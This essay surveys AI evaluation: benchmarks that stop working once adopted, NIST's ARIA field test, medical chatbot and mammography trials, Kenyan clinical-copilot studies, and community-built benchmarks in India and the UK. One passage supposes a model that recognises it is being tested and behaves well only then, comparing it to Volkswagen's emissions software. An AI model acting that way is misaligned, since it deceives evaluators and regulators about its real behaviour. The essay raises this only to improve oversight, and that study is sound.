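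The defence is strongest for tests that outsiders can check and whose results could embarrass the government running them. CAISI's results could have done so because it chose its benchmarks in advance and couldn't drop a test after seeing V4 do well. The NSA's benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't check it. It may still be better than an official's hunch, but a company that disagrees with the result has no published questions or scoring rule to criticise.

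### Oversight that checks its own tests

Even a sound test can stop working after a government adopts it, because a legal pass mark gives companies another reason to train for it (an example of Goodhart's law). Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think regulators should expect this and design oversight that can detect when its own tests are failing. They compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA's contractor had tested the mirror and found it correct, but the testing instrument was faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check, so the telescope sent back blurred pictures after it reached orbit in 1990.

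They propose that oversight bodies regularly review whether a test still measures what it should. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, similar scores among all the leading systems, leaked questions, and rising scores without better results in real use. The health ministry could write 100 new medical questions every year and keep them secret until the test. Suppose model A's successor scores 95% on the old questions and 84% on the new ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the 11-point gap is probably not due to chance. Either the old test no longer measures what it should or the new questions are harder, and the ministry could find out which by giving both sets to doctors.

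Gasser and colleagues also want regulators to use several measures without merging them into one score, because a model can become safer in one respect and worse in another. They want evaluators with different incentives, so that one company or agency can't easily influence them all. And they want the people responsible to ask why a test failed before replacing it. If companies trained on leaked questions, the next public test will probably fail the same way, however hard its questions are.

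The AI Act already requires monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems, so approval doesn't depend only on tests before release. Gasser and colleagues credit the Act for this but point out that monitoring can fail too. For example, if a regulator counts reported incidents, a company can improve its record by making incidents harder to report.

They overstate how directly models adapt to tests when they write that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is happening, with no human in between. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and developers have to use the results to train the next version. Their point about models that can recognise a test is stronger. Such a model could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions check. Fresh questions wouldn't reveal this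 if the model could still tell that they were part of a test, so the ministry would also need evidence from real consultations.

Their most specific proposal is a sunset clause, under which every major test expires unless a review shows that it still works. This would stop regulators from relying on a test out of habit. But each review would give companies another chance to lobby for an easier test. If the legal requirement expired with the test, companies would also gain by delaying a replacement. The ministry could remove that incentive by issuing no new licences until a replacement was ready, but patients would then have to wait for better models.

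## Evaluating AI systems in the settings where they are used

A ministry that licenses models based on their answers to written questions won't find out what happens when a frightened patient describes her own symptoms, or when a doctor with a full waiting room decides whether to take a model's advice. Finding out requires watching people use the model and checking what happens to them afterwards. Researchers often call this holistic evaluation, but they also use the phrase for something narrower.

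Holistic evaluation in the narrow sense means applying many tests and metrics at once. Stanford's HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, scores models on accuracy, bias, toxicity, speed and other qualities. A buyer can then see, for example, that the most accurate model is also the slowest. But HELM tests only how models respond to prepared prompts. Holistic evaluation in the wide sense also covers how people use a system and how it affects institutions.

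*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation to show why the wide sense needs different methods. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot's statements are true by reading them. She has to study readers to find out whether they believe the false statements, and study the networks that carry those statements to find out how far they spread. For a medical model, the same three levels might be whether its advice is right, whether patients understand and follow it, and whether emergency departments fill up with people who could have stayed at home. According to a review the paper cites, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with it.

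One reason for the neglect is that researchers developed benchmarks to compare learning methods. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evaluating a learning method from evaluating an application. A researcher comparing how well two methods learn can reasonably test both on data similar to their training data. A hospital wants to predict what will happen when it uses a model with its own staff, patients and computers. In a sample of 200 conference papers, 195 of which evaluated a model, Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses and few results for separate groups of people. Those omissions may be acceptable in a paper about a learning method, but the hospital can't simply test a model the same way.

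### Lessons from cars and medicines

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from industries with a longer history of safety testing. Metrics have to track real performance, evaluators have to keep revising them, and someone has to fund lasting institutions to carry out the evaluation.

Their example of revision is car safety. The industry at first blamed drivers for accidents, which led to driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well a car protects the people inside it, and European rules later added pedestrians and cyclists. Each change altered what "safe" meant as well as how testers measured it. Evaluations of AI that writes code could change in a similar way. If monitoring showed that the code usually works but users often misunderstand it, benchmark makers could add a test of how easy it is to read.

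The case for institutions also draws on car safety. By one estimate, safety improvements saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Enforceable standards and recalls of faulty cars contributed to this, so the estimate doesn't show what better testing alone would achieve. A general chatbot is also harder to test than a car because it has no single purpose and may answer the same question differently each time. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can evaluate every use, and suggest starting with the riskiest, such as medicine and law. They acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement.

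In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sort questions about AI systems into three orders, according to how wide the effects in question are. First-order questions concern a system's immediate output, such as how often its answers are correct. Second-order questions concern what happens when people use it, such as whether an AI assistant improves the quality of their work. Third-order questions concern wider changes in society, such as which kinds of job will grow or shrink. Benchmarks answer first-order questions, but Schwartz and colleagues argue that they are too limited to answer second-order questions on their own.

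Four methods can help with those:

| Method | What evaluators observe | What they compare | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field test | People trying a system on realistic tasks | Ordinary use with scripted prompts or deliberate attacks | Which problems turn up in ordinary use |
| Randomised trial | What happens to people with and without the system | Groups formed by chance | Whether the system caused a difference |
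| Study of people at work | What they produce after adopting AI | Similar people without it | The probable effect on their work |
| Incident monitoring | Reports of harm after release | Reported harms with the number expected anyway | Which rare harms need investigating |

### A field test

Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks while evaluators record the conversations and ask what the users did next. Several of these researchers had helped plan a smaller exercise at NIST called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoiling the plot, plan a meal or plan a trip.

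NIST tested them in three ways. Evaluators sent a fixed script of prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them for the tasks as an ordinary person might. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse, and gave three examples:

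| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

B looked safer in the scripted test than in the field test, and C looked much more dangerous. The questionnaires, which the scripted test didn't have, could account for part of the difference, but the choice of prompts is a more likely explanation. On the five questions that annotators answered in both tests, C still scores 6.30 with the script and 2.84 in the field. All eight scripted prompts for meals were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have wanted.

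This test relied on human judgement in many places. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, annotators chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers (15%). In the examples, each application's overall score is the highest of its three results, so C scores 6.30, whereas an average would give it 4.16. NIST also uses television spoilers as a substitute for private or dangerous information. An application could avoid revealing how a series ends and still reveal somebody's address, so a field test needs evidence of construct validity just as a benchmark does.

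### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

A randomised trial can show whether a system caused a difference, because people are assigned at random to use it or not. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran one with 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

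The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models:

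| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used chatbots. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to how well people judged what to do next. Of the three models, Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation with people, but the differences between the models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

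The two drops in the table have different causes. The models mentioned the right condition less often in conversation partly because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The second drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. The models sometimes made the problem worse. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

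Tests without human participants would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and for some cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than people did.

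*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains the exam result by pointing out that a benchmark question presents a finished case, although much of a doctor's skill lies in getting the story out of the patient. In an older study it cites, doctors who had only read the referral letter and talked to the patient reached the eventually accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

The trial has limits too. Its participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less fully. The trial used only ten cases, mostly common conditions. But a benchmark that uses written cases has the same limits, and it also doesn't involve a real user.

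### Counting the cancers that screening missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays. In the other group, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists should read them and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, both involving radiologists.

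The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Before analysing the results, the organisers had to decide how much higher this rate could be with AI and still be acceptable, and the protocol set the limit at 20%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. A health service willing to accept only a 10% increase would have had to consider the same data inconclusive.

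AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. This share, called sensitivity, is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, which implies about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The reported sensitivities imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. AI thus helped to find about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still save lives, but these outcomes can't establish that.

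This is much better evidence for a hospital than a score on stored X-rays. It is also entirely quantitative, with a fixed protocol and a pass mark set in advance, so field evaluation can have the procedural objectivity that people value in benchmarks. It still involves the same kind of value judgement, in this case the choice of 20%.

### Better notes, similar patients

Two studies of one tool in Kenya show how much an evaluation's result can depend on the outcome it measures. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She says she would normally have sent him home, but the tool's check led her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed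 a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can help, but a single case can't show how often it does.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits, which OpenAI helped to fund and analyse. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the AI copilot made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

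A mostly different research team then ran a trial with patients' health as the main outcome. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves results for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

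Those percentages slightly favour the control group, but the trial's main analysis slightly favours the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. A plain comparison is unfair if some clinics have sicker patients, so the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician. The adjusted odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a range from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

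The trial also shows that a benefit could have been lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. The tool would have scored well on a benchmark of the warnings alone, which would not have measured how clinicians responded to them.

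### Studies of people at work

Evaluators often can't decide by lot who will use AI, so they compare people who chose to adopt it with similar people who had not. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this with records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these combined effects:

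| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully advertise a 180% gain in commits or a 30% gain in releases. Even the release figure may overstate the benefit to users. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

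Demirer and colleagues think that people have become the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort at the next stage, and both equal 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, and replace each other as poorly as the researchers estimate, output is

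*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *Y* would rise only to 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a system can improve greatly on a programming benchmark while its users release only a little more software.

The weakness of this design is that programmers may adopt a tool just when they are starting a big project and would have written more code anyway. The researchers checked that the matched pairs had similar trends before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks help, but random assignment would have been better. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials that gave autocomplete to randomly chosen programmers. Among 4,867 people, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.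 A smaller randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite found that experienced programmers were 19% less productive with AI agents, but it tested earlier agents and is weak evidence about today's. Neither study measured what users got from the software.

### Watching for rare harms

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a medical tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be about a 63% chance (0.9999⁴⁶⁹³) that none of the 4,693 Kenyan patients in the AI group would be affected. Only monitoring after release covers enough people to find harms that rare.

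Weidinger and colleagues draw on the example of medicine, where doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to public databases. Reports to the American vaccine database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccination was followed by heart muscle inflammation in some people. The authorities issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports of medical devices that failed for patients of some races also led to new guidance on whom to include in trials before sale. A similar database for AI could improve benchmarks by showing benchmark makers which failures to test for.

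Reports of harm can't show by themselves that a product caused it. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and independent reviewers linked none of the cases to the tool. Without the control group, the 14 cases could have seemed alarming. A public database has no control group, so analysts have to estimate how many people use the product, which chatbot companies rarely publish, and how many of those users would have fallen ill anyway. Many harms also go unreported, especially when the user never realises that the advice was wrong.

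### Cost and delay

Large benchmarks aren't cheap, although the usual objection to all these methods is that they cost too much. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people see such work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies waived their charges, and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, a total of about £2,900. Staff time and recruitment added to that, but a developer that can afford to run HELM can also afford to watch a thousand people use its chatbot. A trial with real patients costs far more.

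Delay is a more serious problem. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. The trial of medical chatbots used models from 2024, and the Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models had long surpassed by the time the results appeared. Today's models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but neither of the last two trials can show how well they would do. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the information a model holds and what its users learn.

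Much of the delay came after data collection. The chatbot trial gathered its responses in under eight weeks, and the Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in under three months. The journal received the Kenyan paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it almost six months later. Evaluators could publish first results sooner and keep a protocol ready for repeating a trial whenever a much better model comes out. These steps wouldn't help with mammography, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear.

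Some findings also stay relevant after the models tested have been replaced. People will probably keep leaving out symptoms, so evaluations still have to show that a new medical chatbot can draw them out. Results for a newer product, ChatGPT Health, give some reason for caution. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of the emergency department, in more than half of the emergencies.

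### Comparing systems and settings

Field results are poorly suited to leaderboards. NIST warns that readers can't compare the applications in its three examples, because each did a different task. Most trials compare one system with normal practice, which differs between countries. A trial can compare several models if it uses the same cases for each and assigns users to them at random, as the chatbot trial did, but detecting a difference between two good models this way takes a huge number of people.

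Suppose the hospital wants to know whether treatment fails for 2.0% of patients with model A and 1.6% with model B. For the same risks of error as in Miller's formula for benchmarks, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004²

patients, or about 17,300. That is nearly four times the size of each group in Kenya, and the real number would be higher because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Testers can't reduce it by pairing results, as they can on a benchmark, because a patient can't have the same consultation twice. Hospitals will therefore still need benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, and can save trials for finding out whether a model on it is good enough.

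Results from one place may also not hold elsewhere. The Kenyan tool's effect was in the same direction at 14 of the 16 clinics, but all 16 belonged to one company that had adapted the tool to local diseases and guidelines. Benchmarks have this problem too, since a multiple-choice exam is an unusual setting, but a trial report at least describes where the system was used.

Evaluators can make a result easier to apply elsewhere by recording how the system achieved its effect. In the earlier Kenyan study, clinicians left serious warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits during the first month, about the same rate as in the group without the tool. Penda then coached them individually, tracked their responses and praised those who used the tool well, and the rate fell to 20%, though the underlying model had not changed. A hospital that buys such a tool without coaching its clinicians should expect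 results closer to those of the first month.

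## Who decides what is tested and what counts as good

The organisers of the Swedish mammography trial were willing to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, but the women who would suffer from a missed cancer might have chosen a different limit. Supporters of participatory evaluation think people like these women should have some authority over tests, by helping to choose the questions, the criteria for a good answer and the errors a system is allowed to make.

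Suppose a hospital can run a medical chatbot at two settings. Out of 1,000 patients, the cautious setting misses 5 emergencies and sends 300 people to hospital needlessly. The relaxed setting misses 6 emergencies and causes 60 needless trips. The cautious setting is better only if one missed emergency is worse than 240 needless trips. Someone who lives next to the hospital may be sure it is, but a farm worker who loses two days' wages on each trip may disagree. The test-maker decides which view the score reflects, possibly without asking the farm worker.

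### The argument for community testing

Michelle Ding and three colleagues at Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) argue that communities should decide what is tested and what counts as good. Their paper *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible* (2025) describes a cycle in which companies announce record scores, researchers criticise the benchmarks, and the same researchers build new ones. All this work assumes that a language model is the right tool for the people who will have to use it. Ding and colleagues want researchers to work with civil society organisations and local specialists, who can also conclude that a community shouldn't use a model at all.

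They point to existing tests of how well models handle voting information, journalism and legal analysis, and concede that such methods "might not scale or generalize". Specialists designed those tests, however, and a lawyer who checks a chatbot's legal advice is not in the position of a tenant who may lose her home by following it. Giving authority to affected people takes a longer procedure. For the medical chatbot it might go like this:

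1. Recruit patients, carers and nurses from the places the chatbot will serve, and pay them.
2. Ask them which situations they would want advice about, and write the test questions from their answers.
3. Agree on what makes an answer good, in terms that a marker can check, and on which errors are tolerable.
4. Run the models and have people mark the answers.
5. Publish the results and let anyone affected challenge a question, a criterion or a mark, with somebody obliged to reply.
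6. Change the test where a challenge succeeds, and repeat it as needs change.

### Health questions in three Indian languages

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a project that did much of this in India between June and August 2025. The researchers first interviewed five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what a useful answer looks like. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and a ninth category for everything else.

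Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many concern conflicts that a medical exam would leave out. One worker wrote that older women at home say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth while hospital doctors prevent it, and asked what the family should do. Another had dengue and asked whether eating papaya leaves would help. The researchers' own examples influenced some questions. After they gave one about a snakebite, several workers asked about rat bites.

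Twenty-three speakers of the three languages judged the answers of three models. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, compared answers in pairs, and recorded their reasons as voice notes. The researchers wrote no answer key, partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. The speakers liked Qwen3 best and Llama 3.1 least, with the Indian model Sarvam-M in between.

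The organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details and to consider the user's family and social situation, but neither has its own criterion among the four. The test also allowed each model only one reply, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would follow up well. This is a serious gap because missing details were one reason people in the British chatbot trial got poor advice.

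### Pictures of canes and racing boats

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people what makes a picture of an object from their own culture acceptable. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, nine came from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat, in online workshops. The blind participants worked from descriptions of the pictures.

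The researchers turned the participants' reasons into 48 yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for instance, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion for its object. When the researchers applied the criteria to 300 pictures from five image generators, 40% of the canes passed and none of the 50 racing boats did.

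They also had GPT-4o write criteria for comparison. Its list for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind reader. The participants' experience exposed this mistake. Some notetakers have braille keys and others have an ordinary keyboard, but the blind participants preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because these suit their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. This was a wish about how the devices should be shown, so no photograph could prove it wrong.

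In both projects, the researchers kept most of the authority:

| Decision | Health questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Researchers, with topics drawn from the organisations' advice | Researchers, some of whom belong to the communities |
| Questions or prompts | Data workers | Researchers |
| Criteria | Researchers, from the organisations' advice | Researchers, from the participants' reasons |
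| Marking | Speakers of the three languages, and two AI models | Researchers, and GPT-4o |
| Challenges and revision | Reviews by the organisations planned for later rounds | One-off workshops with no later round |

Johnson and colleagues call their method consultation and say more work is needed on methods that give communities real power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) hold that democratising AI requires democratic governance. They regard exercises such as Meta's Community Forums, in which the company asked the public for their views, as promising first steps. By that standard, these two projects are also first steps, because no participant could overturn a result.

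### Does participation make a test more objective?

Branford and Kraft take their ideal from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In what Kitcher calls a well-ordered science, people choose the aims and methods of research through the best available approximation to an ideal conversation, which would include every human point of view "under conditions of mutual engagement". Nobody could hold such a conversation, but the ideal suggests asking who was missing from any real consultation and whether the participants had to answer one another.

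Branford and Kraft's version would tie each AI evaluation to a particular place and use, repeat it regularly, and let people contest it. They want regulators to provide the places where this can happen, and communities to lead the work so that the people who do it are the ones who benefit.

They believe this would make evaluation more objective as well as fairer. Like Longino, they think a claim's authority comes from surviving criticism by people with different assumptions. They argue that the companies that build AI systems now largely decide how to evaluate them and profit from the results, so the people best placed to notice a fault often have no standing to point it out.

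The braille notetaker example supports their argument, since anyone who uses one would have spotted the mistake. In general, whether a group catches such mistakes depends on who takes part. Suppose one in ten members of a community would notice a certain fault in a test. A random group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one of them, and a random group of 27 has a 94% chance. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks rather than at random, and people who know the same researchers may share blind spots.

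Participants can introduce errors as well as remove them. One of the Indian workers had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked whether this was true. If most of a community believed it, a vote could put it into the answer key. Branford and Kraft's argument therefore applies to participants who have to give reasons and hear objections, and does not support simply counting opinions. A local test that changes every year also loses some procedural objectivity, as one-off competitions do.

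### Voting and public red-teaming

Some evaluations are already open to the public. Anyone can vote on Arena, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held what was then the largest public AI red-teaming event. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao (2024) object to the claim that such crowdsourcing makes AI democratic.

They argue that such schemes collect opinions only in forms that developers can use to improve their models. Visitors to Arena can vote, but they have no way to persuade other voters, form an alliance with them or argue that nobody should use either model for the task, so the formula that combines the votes adds up opinions formed without discussion. They also object that volunteers give time and data to companies but gain no control over the product, which they summarise as "contribution is capture". For example,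 a volunteer could help improve a model that her employer later uses to monitor her.

Whether the complaint about discussion is fair depends on what the votes are for. To find out which answers people like, it is better to ask them separately, because a few confident speakers could sway the rest. Deciding what the ranking should measure does require discussion, but Arena's voters don't decide that. "Exploitation" also seems too strong a word for the treatment of casual visitors, who get free answers from leading models and can leave at any time. The point about control is harder to answer, because Arena gives developers data and private scores, while voters have no comparable power over the models.

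sarin and Bao admit that their two complaints pull in opposite directions. Deliberation takes more time than voting, so a company that adds it without sharing power gets even more free work. They think the only way out is for contributors to gain real influence over how companies develop and use the models. They also concede that, because they didn't commit to one theory of democracy, they could offer few concrete proposals.

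Paying people helps, but the sums can be small. Samiksha paid its workers 10 rupees per question, or about 8,100 rupees for all 810. That is slightly less than the £75 Johnson and colleagues paid each British participant (their Indian participants got 500 rupees each). The five civil society organisations received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay such organisations in future.

CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025) attributes part of the problem to American funding cuts, which it says fall hardest on the institutions that study AI's social effects. It welcomes a plan by ten philanthropic leaders to spend $500 million over five years on giving people a stake in AI's future. The hope is that researchers will then work with communities instead of using language models as cheap substitutes for participants.

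### Who speaks for the community, and what if it disagrees?

Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, so its questions about caring for old people were all written by younger people. Fourteen of the writers had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The organisations that advised the researchers warned them that this advice was no substitute for hearing from users.

Open voting doesn't guarantee a representative group either. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) criticises Arena because English accounts for 76.3% of the prompts in a sample of chatbot conversations, and because nobody from communities in the Global South helped to design its criteria. The figure suggests that people who use only Malayalam have little influence on the overall ranking, though the language of a prompt is a poor guide to where its writer lives, since many Indians and Nigerians write in English.

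Members of the same community also disagree. In the picture workshops, participants gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the images. Some accepted a guide cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the researchers left red tape out of the criteria. Dropping disputed points makes a test easier to apply, but Johnson and colleagues warn that it may favour the dominant view. If eight of ten people don't care about a feature and the other two find its absence insulting, a test made only of agreed points will leave it out.

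In India, one organisation wanted answers to be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Organisations also reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers liked longer ones. The researchers' criterion of "completeness and conciseness" requires enough detail without too many words, so each marker has to decide how much is enough. Scores varied more on completeness than on any other criterion. Separate results for patients and health workers would have been more useful than one criterion meant to suit both.

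Local criteria can still support comparisons. Suppose that model A meets 70% of the criteria in a Keralan test and 60% in a London one, while model B meets 60% and 75%. A hospital in Kerala should choose A and one in London should choose B. As with any mix of tests, the overall winner would depend on how the two tests were weighted. Neither hospital needs an overall winner, but a developer that wants to sell one model everywhere might.

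*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes a compromise for systems that process speech. Researchers would keep their overall metrics but pair each one with at least one evaluation in which affected people define success and interpret the results. Researchers could still compare systems on the same metrics, but the local tests would take more work as the number of communities grew. Johnson and colleagues accept that nobody could run their workshops for thousands of communities. They suggest asking people to check criteria written by an AI model, and holding full workshops only where people's views differ widely from those criteria.

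### When social criteria become a contest

Orr and Kang welcome newer benchmarks for bias, safety and energy use, but they expect trouble when testers turn social criteria into scores, and warn that developers may end up competing on these too. A developer could train an image generator on the guide-cane criteria until every cane passed, then advertise it as the most culturally appropriate model on the market. The model's pictures could still show blind people as helpless, because the criteria cover only the cane.

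Yet the canes would be correct, a real improvement that the developer might never have made without a score. Orr and Kang's warning is therefore a better argument against relying on one fixed score than against scoring social qualities at all. If a community could add criteria, it could respond by adding one for how pictures portray the cane's user.

Automatic marking makes the danger greater. Ranking many models by hand is slow, so both research teams tried AI judges. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on 78% to 88% of the pictures of each object, but so few pictures deserved to pass that, for every object except the cane, a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the humans at least as often. GPT-4o also passed 17% of the racing boats, all of which were wrong.

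In the Indian project, people's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the AI judges' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may be partly because people differ in how strictly they mark. But GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M above Qwen3, so replacing the human markers with it would have changed the winner. Developers competing on such a leaderboard would be trying to get high scores from GPT-4o, even though Indian organisations had inspired the criteria. Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace people here, and suggest using them for a rough ranking while people check the most important or risky cases.

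A company could also bias the process earlier by inviting only people who already like its product. To detect this, outsiders would have to know who recruited and paid the participants, which criteria the organisers dropped, and whether anyone objected.

### What participants can and cannot settle

People who use a chatbot have a strong claim to decide whether a missed emergency is worse than 240 needless trips, but testers have to count how many emergencies it misses. Similarly, the Indian workers could show that people want advice about papaya leaves and dengue, but only medical research can establish whether the leaves help. The workers seem to have recognised this limit, since they said accuracy was hard to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance. Hamna and colleagues now want experts to assess accuracy and safety using separate criteria.

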